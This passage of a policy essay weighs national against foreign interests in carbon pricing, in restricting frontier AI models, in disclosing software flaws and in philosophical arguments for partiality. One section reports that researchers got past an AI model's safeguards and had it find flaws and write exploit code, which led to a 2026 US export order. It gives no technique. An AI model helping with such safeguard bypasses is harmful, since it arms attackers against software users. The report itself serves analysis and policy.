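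Sweden's carbon price also doesn't show how much its government cares about foreigners. Sweden has little more than a thousandth of the world's population, so almost all the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide falls on other countries. If the worldwide damage is $40, Sweden's price of $67 implies that it weights harm to foreigners about 1.7 times as heavily as harm to Swedes. If the damage is $190, the figure the Biden administration used, the weight is about 0.35. Neither weight is right if Sweden taxes carbon partly to raise revenue.

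### From global to domestic counting and back

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The White House budget office's Circular A-4 gives the general rules for such calculations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately, according to *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future.

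The Obama administration made an exception for climate. From 2010, nearly all federal analyses of climate rules used a global value, which by 2016 was about $42 a ton in that year's dollars, according to *Think Global* (Howard and Schwartz, 2017). Officials argued that American emissions harm everyone and that the United States needed other countries to cut theirs. Opponents replied in court that only 10 per cent of the benefit went to Americans, which would make the domestic value about $4.

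Whether a government counts harm to everyone or only to its own people could change a decision. In 2015, the US Forest Service estimated the effects of allowing new coal mining in Colorado. It concluded that the plan was acceptable if only harm to Americans counted, but that doing nothing might be better if harm to everyone counted. It proposed going ahead. After criticism, it dropped the domestic figures in 2016, but it also lowered its estimate of the emissions and still recommended approval.

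Howard and Schwartz, who work at an institute that defended the global value in court, rely mainly on reciprocity. They argue that the United States should set an example because it stands to gain a great deal if other countries also count harm abroad. They add that harm abroad comes back through trade, migration and disease, which makes a purely domestic figure unreliable. The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi, whom they criticise, call this reciprocity "elusive". The argument for reciprocity depends on whether other governments respond to how American agencies count harm, and the two-country game gives a rough idea of how much response is enough. In that game, a 10-point increase in the chance of reciprocation justified the sacrifice because the other side's cooperation was worth ten times as much as the sacrifice.

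In March 2017, the first Trump administration disbanded the group that produced the global estimates, and agencies went back to counting only domestic damages. Under President Biden, they returned to global values. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the figure was $190 a ton by the end of his term. A lower discount rate is one reason for the increase from $42 to $190. Both figures are global values, so the increase doesn't reflect greater concern for foreigners.

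In November 2023, the Biden administration also rewrote Circular A-4 to let agencies take a global view more generally. Most of the nine experts who reviewed the draft thought its change of scope was ill-advised, according to Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. The new version let agencies leave out the national figure if estimating it was impractical. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, find it implausible that agencies couldn't produce even a rough estimate. Both worked in the White House office that reviews regulations when the 2003 version of the circular came out, so they are partly defending their own practice.

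President Trump restored the 2003 version in January 2025. In May, Clark (2025), then acting head of the same White House office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider only domestic climate effects unless the law required more, in order to "prioritize the interests of the American people". Clark also wrote that agencies would need to put a monetary value on emissions in "few to none" cases, because the estimates were too uncertain.

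A low weight on foreigners can't explain this second instruction. A government that gave foreigners no weight (w = 0) would still count the harm to Americans, which is $19 a ton, a tenth of $190. When agencies leave the harm out of the calculation, they in effect count it as zero for Americans too, so officials who invoke the national interest may be ignoring part of it.

The 2003 rules still applied in late 2026, though by then American climate policy was mostly argued on other grounds. In September, the Environmental Protection Agency repealed part of its limits on carbon from power plants, mostly for technical and cost reasons, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). Graham and Noe expect future guidance to require separate national and global figures for climate rules, so that policymakers can decide how to weigh them. The frequent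 reversals make reciprocity harder, because a foreign government that matches an American policy has to expect the next president to abandon it.

### How models differ from carbon

A government that starts giving foreigners more weight will always emit less carbon, but it might release a flaw-finding model it would otherwise have withheld, or withhold a pathogen model it would otherwise have released. So an agreement to give harm abroad more weight would not settle whether governments should release more or less.

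Carbon does its damage gradually, so governments can revise their estimates and adjust their policies over decades. The estimates are far from exact, as the change from $42 to $190 a ton shows, but every ton does about the same harm wherever it comes from, and governments can use one figure for thousands of decisions. Because model access has no standard unit, officials have to estimate the harm of each release separately. A single mistake with open weights could do a great deal of damage before anyone can correct it.

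Access to a hosted model is easier to bargain over than carbon emissions, because a government can grant or deny it country by country. A country's emission cuts benefit free-riders too, so it can punish them only by polluting more, which hurts everyone, or by other means such as tariffs. With a hosted model, A can cut off B's access when B withholds and restore it when B shares again, without affecting anyone else. This suits the conditional sharing that sustains cooperation in the repeated game. It would not work for open weights, because nobody can take them back after release.

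Targeting also lets countries with strong models share them with each other and exclude the rest. That would solve the dilemma between A and B but leave a third country, with no model of its own, as exposed as before. A country outside a model-sharing agreement may get nothing from it, whereas a country that does nothing about its emissions still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

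## What did the United States weigh when it restricted frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026, the United States government tried to bar all foreigners from using two AI models, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use them. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The evidence therefore comes from company statements, officials' remarks to reporters and people who objected. It is enough to estimate only some terms of the break-even formula.

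### From launch to reinstatement

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

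The government learned of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The letter barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut both models down worldwide. Its older models stayed online.

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 100 people had signed it when Broadband Breakfast published *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June, describes the order as a significant new use of a 2018 export-control law, with consequences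 for American competitiveness.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

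*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI was about to launch its own new models, the GPT-5.6 family, the government asked it to start with vetted partners only. The wider release followed in July. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the government's preview of GPT-5.6 as mandatory. Executive Order 14409 had made such reviews voluntary only weeks earlier, but after June developers had good reason to treat a government request as an order.

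The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle, and as the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to take part in it. Such a clearinghouse could help foreigners a great deal if it quickly passes flaws to the companies that can repair them, though it would help them much less if American agencies could hold some back for their own use.

### Two accounts of the order

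The administration presented the order as a last resort. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official described hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. According to Lawfare, Sacks also claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

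Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so recalling models for narrow failures would stop almost every new release. Its statement that day did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

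Both sides agree that someone got past the safeguards but disagree about how much an attacker would gain from it. Public accounts also differ on which model was involved. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said another company had claimed to get past the safeguards on Mythos, while Anthropic and Sacks both referred to Fable 5.

The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials more willing to act and Anthropic less willing to yield. But it isn't evidence that the security concern was a pretext, since a government that distrusts a company could also sincerely worry about its safeguards.

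The order made no exception for any nationality, so it treated allies the same as rivals. The government may have given all foreigners the same weight, or it may have had no time to write exceptions. Later in June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems might be only months away. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the statement's advice to use AI "deliberately to strengthen defense". The partners did not mention the order or name any company, but for most of that month their own defenders could not use the strongest models for defense.

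Access later widened through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, which grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. An ally that suddenly lost a service on a Friday evening may still want an alternative. The newsletter predicts that other countries will build their own frontier models or turn to suppliers with fewer restrictions.

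### What goes into the formula

To calculate the break-even weight for the June order, officials would have needed to know what the United States gained, how much the order changed worldwide harm, how much of that harm fell on Americans, and what else foreigners lost.

**The national gain** is mostly unknown, because the government has not said which attackers it expected to stop. The gain that fits the stated reason is protection against attacks while Anthropic repaired the safeguards. The order may also have made Anthropic repair them faster, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the company would have worked as quickly without a shutdown. The order could not have given American defenders a head start at first, because they lost the models too. They would have had little time to use any later lead, because foreigners lost Fable 5 for only 19 days.

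The best documented factor is whether rivals could use other models instead. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that any adversary could already download. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The open letter's signatories argued similarly that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

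Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had produced. An attacker with more time might have got more out of the same technique. The results also don't apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and for which rivals had no public substitute.

**Foreign defenders** certainly suffered losses, but nobody has measured them. AI Village helped draft the open letter, and its *On Fable and Export Controls* points out that independent and open-source developers, many of them not American, increasingly rely on AI to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. They also have less time to make those repairs, because attackers now exploit flaws sooner after they are reported.

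However, if GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws, defenders lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable, just as attackers gained little from the bypass. The critics can claim a serious loss to defenders only if Fable 5 was better at something other than what Amazon demonstrated. That is plausible, since a developer who has to understand and rewrite a large program needs more from a model than the demonstration required. But the critics would need evidence that Fable 5 was better at such work, and they would have to explain why the same advantage wouldn't also help an attacker who got past the safeguards.

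**Harm returning home** was probably a substantial share of the total harm. American companies and agencies run a great deal of open-source software that foreigners maintain, so a flaw left unrepaired abroad often affects American systems too. American defenders also lost access to the tools during the two-week worldwide shutdown. Nobody has estimated the home share, but it was surely higher in those two weeks than it would have been if only foreigners had lost access.

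What matters most is whether the order raised or lowered harm worldwide, and the answer could go either way. Suppose the country gained 5 units from the order apart from any change in worldwide harm, foreigners lost 20 units in benefits apart from safety, and a fifth of any change in harm fell on the country. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the answer:

| Effect of the order on worldwide harm | Nation's net result | Foreigners' net result | Break-even weight |
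|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 50 | +15 | +20 | None, because both gain |
| Lowers it by 20 | +9 | −4 | 2.25 |
| Raises it by 20 | +1 | −36 | 0.03 |

The first row applies if the bypass would have given criminals a powerful new tool. In that case, keeping it from them protected foreigners as well as Americans, and the government could justify the order without favoring its own citizens. In the second row, foreigners lose slightly, but even an impartial government would act. In the third row, attackers already had substitutes and the order mainly set defenders back, so the order is justified only if a foreigner counts for less than about a thirtieth as much as a citizen. Even then, the country itself would be worse off if American users lost more than 1 further unit.

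On the public evidence, the third row seems closest to the truth for the capability Amazon demonstrated. But officials had to decide on a Friday, before Anthropic had tested the other models thoroughly, and they may have had evidence they did not share. A brief precaution against an unlikely disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster later proves impossible. It becomes harder to defend the longer the order stays in force after better evidence arrives.

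The approval on 26 June is harder to explain as a precaution. It restored Mythos 5 to American organisations but left foreign partners waiting, although Anthropic had vetted them too. A way around Fable 5's safeguards didn't justify treating the two groups differently, since partners already received Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Officials may have thought that they could check American organisations faster, or that the model was easier to steal abroad. They may also have wanted American companies to repair their systems first. Officials could have acted for either of the first two reasons and still cared a good deal about foreigners, but the third is the national gain in the flaw-finding case. The decision alone isn't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

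### Keep the flaw or report it?

American officials have long faced a similar choice about individual software flaws. When an agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The government decides between the two through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

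Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, a board from ten departments and agencies considers each flaw. The CIA and the Defense Department have seats, but so do the departments of State, Commerce and the Treasury. The starting point is disclosure, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. If the board keeps one, it looks at the decision again every year. Its criteria fall under four headings:

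- **Defence:** how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, whether another method would work as well, and whether disclosure would expose the agency's sources.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known.
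- **International partnerships:** what would happen to its relations with other countries.

The charter's headings cover most of the break-even formula. The second covers the national gain, and the first covers the harm and the adversaries' chance of a substitute. But no heading separately covers harm to foreigners. They matter under the fourth if their governments would be angry, and they benefit under the first when they use the same software as Americans. A flaw in a program that only a poor country's hospitals use would therefore count for very little, even if keeping it secret put many patients at risk.

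The best-known case in which keeping a software flaw secret went badly is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Nakashima and Timberg of the Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. One former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence. After someone stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online in April.

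In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies worldwide. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Three American companies, Merck, FedEx and Mondelez, reported almost $1.5 billion of that, so the American share was about 15 per cent or more.

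If the NSA had known all this in advance, a government that ignored foreigners would have kept the flaw secret only if the intelligence was worth more than $1.5 billion. A government that gave foreigners a weight of 0.1 would have required $2.35 billion. But the NSA could not know, and if it had put the chance of such a leak at one in ten, the second figure would have fallen to $235 million. Years of excellent intelligence might well be worth that. The decision to keep the flaw secret also can't be blamed for the full $10 billion, because NotPetya had other ways of spreading and many victims had not installed a patch that was three months old.

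EternalBlue became public through theft, but a secret flaw can also lose its value because someone else finds it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 secret flaws and the tools that exploit them, and estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 per cent of such a stock within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked at several thousand reported flaws in browsers and other software, and concluded that 15 to 20 per cent are found again within a year.

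If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw within five years is about 25 per cent on the first estimate and 56 to 67 per cent on the second. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from people who had chosen them partly because they were hard to find, while the second study counted flaws that several people reported to the maker. Neither study could count discoveries that foreign intelligence agencies kept secret.

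Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of its launch, according to ITWeb, and attackers with comparable models could search the same code. Rediscovery is probably faster now, so keeping a flaw secret is riskier. A decision to do so that was reasonable in 2017 could be a mistake in 2026, even if the government gave foreigners' interests the same weight.

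### The request to stop looking

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress in finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that let small teams continue if they coordinated closely with the NSA.

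On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they appeared to be continuing their tests.

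Keeping the methods secret makes more sense here than for most software flaws because repairs take longer. A software maker can often publish a repair within weeks, but organisations have to replace their old encryption one system at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to replace theirs and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Suppose that, on average, a bank needs a year to replace its encryption and adversaries would need two years to find the weakness themselves. If each side's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, the bank has a two-in-three chance of finishing first. If the adversaries would need only six months, the bank's chance is one in three, and publishing the method would reduce it to almost nothing.

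Pausing research has different effects from keeping results secret. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not protect what the companies had already found or slow anyone working on the problem independently. It would also stop defenders from learning which other systems are weak. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether adversaries would get the next discovery mostly by theft or by their own research.

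The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to a pause because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, but distinguishes these measures from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

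The companies' experience supports her view. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same. But this is weak evidence about China, because Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models and more computing power than their Chinese competitors. They also haven't revealed exactly when each made its discovery.

An episode from July also shows that a pause could block useful security research. According to ITWeb, Anthropic disclosed on 28 July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. Because HAWK was only a candidate, publishing the weakness gave attackers little help and may have prevented the adoption of a flawed standard. A rule against all such research would have blocked this work, but a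 rule about disclosing weaknesses in systems already in use would not have.

The NSA could gain from secrecy, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it alone knew of a weakness, it might eventually read messages that foreigners believed were safe. By urging organisations to replace the affected encryption, it gave up much of that advantage, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. This is better evidence of how the agency weighed secrecy against protection than any official statement. But it doesn't show concern for foreigners, since American banks and government agencies use the same encryption, and a government that gave no weight to foreigners would still want to protect them.

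Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called on the companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*), but he named only the American people when he described the administration's own guiding aim. In this case he didn't have to choose between American and global interests, because the new encryption protects both.

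### National interest as a reason to release

In July 2026, both sides of the dispute over open-weight models appealed to the national interest. The argument for release had been official American policy since July 2025, when the Trump administration wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". If foreign companies and universities build on American models, the United States gains influence that would otherwise go to China.

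The June order strengthened this argument. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight could keep using an open model on its own computers, whatever Washington decided, and many of the best open models were Chinese. The more often the United States cuts off hosted models, the more it needs open models of its own to keep foreign users.

The national argument against releasing a model openly is that rivals can download it too. Chinese companies could study a leading American open model and build on it, and hostile intelligence agencies could use it without being monitored. This argument is much weaker if a Chinese company has already published an equally good model, and an American release could then win back some users.

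Both arguments leave out harm to foreigners, so either can conflict with global safety. A government seeking influence abroad or export earnings may release a model that an impartial government would withhold.

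## What entitles a government to favour its own people?

A government that keeps a model at home for its country's benefit, or releases one to win foreign customers, assumes that it may give its own people's interests more weight than foreigners'. Most people would agree, but philosophers who defend this partiality disagree about what justifies it. The justification matters because it limits how far a government may favour its own people. For instance, if a government may do so only because this is an efficient way of looking after everyone, it loses that entitlement when the arrangement stops working.

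The flaw-finding model is a good test case. In the original example, the country gained 10 units by withholding the model and foreigners lost 100, mostly through attacks. A government can therefore defend withholding it only if it may give foreigners' interests less than a tenth of the weight it gives its citizens'. If these foreigners also have nothing to trade, Parfit's argument doesn't help them, and the question is what the government still owes them.

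### The case for counting everyone equally

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for impartiality in 1972. He argued that anyone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The example illustrates his principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance or nationality, so a foreigner's death counts as much as a neighbour's.

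By this standard, the government has to release the model. But Singer also offered a weaker version, which excuses people who would have to give up anything morally significant. Whether it excuses the government depends on what the country's 10 units consist of. Extra bargaining power over allies hardly counts as morally significant, but earlier repairs to the country's own hospitals do, so the weaker version would let the government withhold the model to secure them.

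Critics think impartiality is too demanding. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, retells an example William Godwin used in 1793. You have time to rescue only one person from a burning house, either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin chose the benefactor, and few people since have agreed with him. But Goodin points out that the usual reasons for saving one's mother, which concern personal attachment, apply only weakly to strangers who share a nationality. A defender of national priority therefore needs a reason that applies to millions of people who will never meet.

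Another argument for impartiality is that nobody chooses where to be born. Caney defends global equality in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, and elsewhere he compares nationality to class and ethnicity, which people also don't choose and which shouldn't decide how well their lives go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, critics similarly objected that John Rawls's theory of justice, which limited inequalities inside a state, ignored the fact that being born into one state and not another is also "morally arbitrary".

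Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, replies that "morally arbitrary" has two meanings. A feature can be arbitrary because the person isn't responsible for it, or because nobody should take it into account, and the first doesn't imply the second. People born with a disability aren't responsible for it, yet nearly everyone thinks it entitles them to extra resources. Nationality could likewise be unchosen and still affect what people are owed.

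The reply defeats the argument from luck, but it doesn't show that nationality matters. Miller's example also supports the foreigners in the test case. If need ought to count even though it is unchosen, a hospital that faces attackers and has no comparable tool has a strong claim to the model, whatever country it is in.

Foreigners' claim to protection from serious harm also doesn't depend on a principle of global equality, which is what Caney and Miller mainly disagree about. Caney wants people with the same talent and motivation to have the same opportunities wherever they are born. Miller doubts that anyone could define "the same opportunities" across cultures. If Icelanders had better schools and the Portuguese had better beaches, for example, there would be no shared standard for deciding who had better opportunities. But he agrees that the extreme deprivation in the poorest countries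 is unjust, even without a principle of equality. A government could therefore agree with Miller about equality and still owe foreigners this protection.

### Dividing up the work

Goodin derives governments' special duties to their own citizens from duties that everyone owes to everyone. If hundreds of people on a beach all try to rescue one swimmer, they get in each other's way and more people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty to the swimmer is the duty everyone on the beach already had, assigned to one person. Goodin argues that borders similarly assign each person to a government that is supposed to protect them. Most of these assignments are accidents of history, but they can work well if every government is capable of doing its part.

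On this view, the weight on foreigners is 1, the same as on citizens, and national priority comes entirely from what each government does best. Suppose a million dollars prevents three units of harm at home, where officials know the systems and can order repairs, but only one unit abroad. An impartial government would spend the money at home, and so would a government that cared nothing for foreigners, so their budgets would look the same.

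The flaw-finding model is different because it does much more good abroad than the country gains by keeping it, and foreign engineers can do the work themselves once they have it. Withholding it also makes it harder for other governments to protect their own people, and that protection was supposed to be the reason this government didn't have to help them. Goodin argues that every state needs enough resources for the people in its care, and that the world should reallocate them if some states have too few. When a state can't or won't protect someone, all other states become responsible for that person, just as all the doctors in a hospital are responsible for a patient whom a clerical error has left without one. It is then wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at that person's expense. He thinks such failures are common enough that giving priority to compatriots is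 often, and perhaps usually, wrong.

A government could object that a responsibility shared by all states belongs to none in particular. Goodin concedes something like this about refugees, since he thinks states together owe them a home but no single state does. But he also holds that if only one party can carry out a rescue, the duty falls on that party. In the test case, rival intelligence services have an equally good tool, but they are among the attackers that foreign hospitals need protection from. If several friendly countries had equal models, each would have a weaker duty, and one country's restriction would also do less damage.

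Many people will object to this account because compatriots seem to matter for their own sake, not because an efficient scheme assigned them to us. Goodin's evidence against this objection is that states often have to treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may conscript its citizens, tax them when they live abroad, and requisition their ships, but it may not do these things to foreigners abroad. When he wrote, an American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but the cap would not have limited what Canadians could claim if fallout had crossed the border. If shared nationality simply made every duty stronger, states would have to be more careful with their citizens than with foreigners in these respects.

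One could explain the pattern by thinking of a nation as a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. This is also a common justification for national priority. On this view, foreigners have no claim to the benefits because they haven't contributed. Goodin objects that such a club would have to admit every guest worker who contributes more than they receive, and exclude citizens with severe disabilities who never will. No decent country excludes those citizens, and many countries don't admit all of those workers. The American order of June 2026 didn't base access on contribution either, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped to build.

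### Ties between compatriots

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, isn't founded on injustice, and couldn't be what it is without those duties. Friendship is the obvious example, because two people who never did more for each other than for strangers wouldn't be friends. He thinks national ties also meet these conditions. A shared identity gives people enough solidarity to govern themselves democratically and to support those who fall ill or lose their jobs.

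Shared national identity is a better argument for partiality among members of a nation than for partiality by a government. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* lists territory, ethnic origin, language, religion, political institutions and culture among the things that can unite a nation, and most nations have several of them. But a state may contain more than one nation, and a nation may be spread over several states. A government that relied on national identity would have to explain why it favours citizens who don't share that identity over foreigners who do.

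Miller also holds that a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even for a large benefit to its own people, but may give its own people extra weight when it decides whom to help or to protect from others. If withholding the model counts only as failing to protect foreigners from criminals, he would allow some partiality. It is hard to say how much, and Brock, in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice*, objects that Miller leaves the strength of duties to foreigners unclear.

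One of Miller's own examples suggests an answer. When a child goes missing, he writes, it is equally bad whoever the child is, and the police should search equally hard in every case. A parent may still spend every hour looking for their own child, but anyone who has information that might help find a distant child should give it to the police at once. Sharing a finished model is more like passing on information than joining the search, because the country keeps its own copy and foreign engineers do most of the work. Sharing is a bigger sacrifice than making a telephone call, since the country gives up its 10 units. Even so, not being the parent wouldn't justify keeping quiet about a missing child to preserve a modest advantage.

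Miller's account of global justice creates a further difficulty for the government because it requires states to respect basic human rights everywhere, avoid exploiting vulnerable communities, and give every community the opportunity to govern itself and achieve social justice. In the test case, part of the country's gain came from bargaining over access. If the other country is poor and its hospitals are under attack, driving a hard bargain looks a lot like exploitation. According to the Carnegie Council's review of his work, Miller also recognises a responsibility to protect the basic human rights of people in other states.

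Self-determination gives the government a better argument. Miller points out that nations that start equal will soon become unequal because they choose different policies. If the world kept transferring resources to restore equality, nations would no longer live with the results of their choices. A country that invested in universities, power stations and data centres could therefore claim the rewards of having strong AI companies. But it can collect those rewards by selling access and taxing the profits, so self-determination is a much better justification for charging foreign hospitals for the model than for refusing to sell it to them.

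Hurka (1997), in *The Justification of National Partiality*, starts from partiality towards a spouse or children, which most people accept, and asks whether nations resemble families in the relevant way. He argues that people who have done good together, or have suffered together, have reason to care more about each other afterwards. Compatriots share such a history if they have jointly maintained institutions that gave them security, freedom or health care. Their ties are much less intimate than family ties, so the partiality should be weaker.

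People in different countries can also share a history. American and foreign programmers have spent decades building open-source software that nearly everyone uses. Allied soldiers have fought together, and allied intelligence services have shared warnings about attacks. On Hurka's reasoning, these foreigners have some of the claim that compatriots have, and perhaps more than a citizen who has just arrived. A government that excludes all foreigners therefore can't rely on his argument. The argument also gives a nation less support for favouring its own people if they have mostly done harm together.

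Neither Miller nor Hurka puts a number on partiality, but neither argument comes close to supporting a weight below 0.1 when foreigners face serious harm. If a government counts a foreigner at a third of a citizen, the foreigners' loss of 100 units still counts as about 33, more than three times the 10-unit gain. Milder ways of favouring citizens are easier to defend. Suppose the government withholds the model for only two weeks while its own hospitals make repairs. It still gains 10 units, but foreigners lose only 15. The break-even weight is then 0.67, so a government that counted a foreigner at half a citizen would take the head start. It could also serve its own hospitals first if there weren't enough computers for everyone, or charge foreigners more than citizens.

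Partiality may also cover only some of a compatriot's interests. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* compares nationality with being colleagues. A person has special reason to help a colleague succeed in the job they share, but not in a second job elsewhere. If compatriots are bound together by the institutions they jointly maintain, they may owe each other special help with public services such as hospitals and the courts. It is much less clear that they owe it to the shareholders of one AI company, so a government should not automatically give extra weight to every part of the national gain.

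### Living under the same laws

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base special duties on the power of the state. Blake starts from the value of running one's own life. A state interferes with this when it forces people to pay taxes and obey property laws, so it owes each of them a justification. Someone who ends up with very little can demand to know why the state enforces rules that leave others with much more. A foreigner doesn't live under those rules, so can't make the same demand. Blake therefore thinks duties of economic equality hold only within a state.

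Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) adds that citizens are also responsible for the laws that bind them. In a passage quoted in the Mises Review, Nagel interprets Rawls as objecting to arbitrary inequalities only among "fellow participants in a collective enterprise" that imposes its institutions by force. People in different countries are not part of the same enterprise, so Nagel thinks they don't owe each other equality.

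But both philosophers mainly address how people should share income and opportunities. As *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains, Nagel separates the duties of equality that citizens owe each other from humanitarian duties that hold between all people. Humanitarian duties require that everyone has enough to meet their basic needs, however much others have. If an American company earns $10 billion from a model, the coercion argument supports spending the tax revenue on Americans. It has little bearing on a foreign hospital that can't treat patients because criminals have locked its computers. Those patients need basic medical care, which Nagel's humanitarian duties cover.

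Nagel can still be read as asking governments to do very little for people in other states. The Carnegie Council's reviewer says that Nagel recognises only duties of charity towards them, and a government might think that charity can wait until its own interests are safe. But the permission to withhold the model would then come from the weakness of the duty of charity, not from coercion, because showing that the state owes its citizens equality doesn't establish how little it owes others.

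The coercion argument also implies a different boundary from the one in most export controls. Foreign residents must obey the same laws and pay the same taxes as citizens, so the state owes them the same justification. An order based on nationality, like the American one, excludes some people whom Blake's argument would protect.

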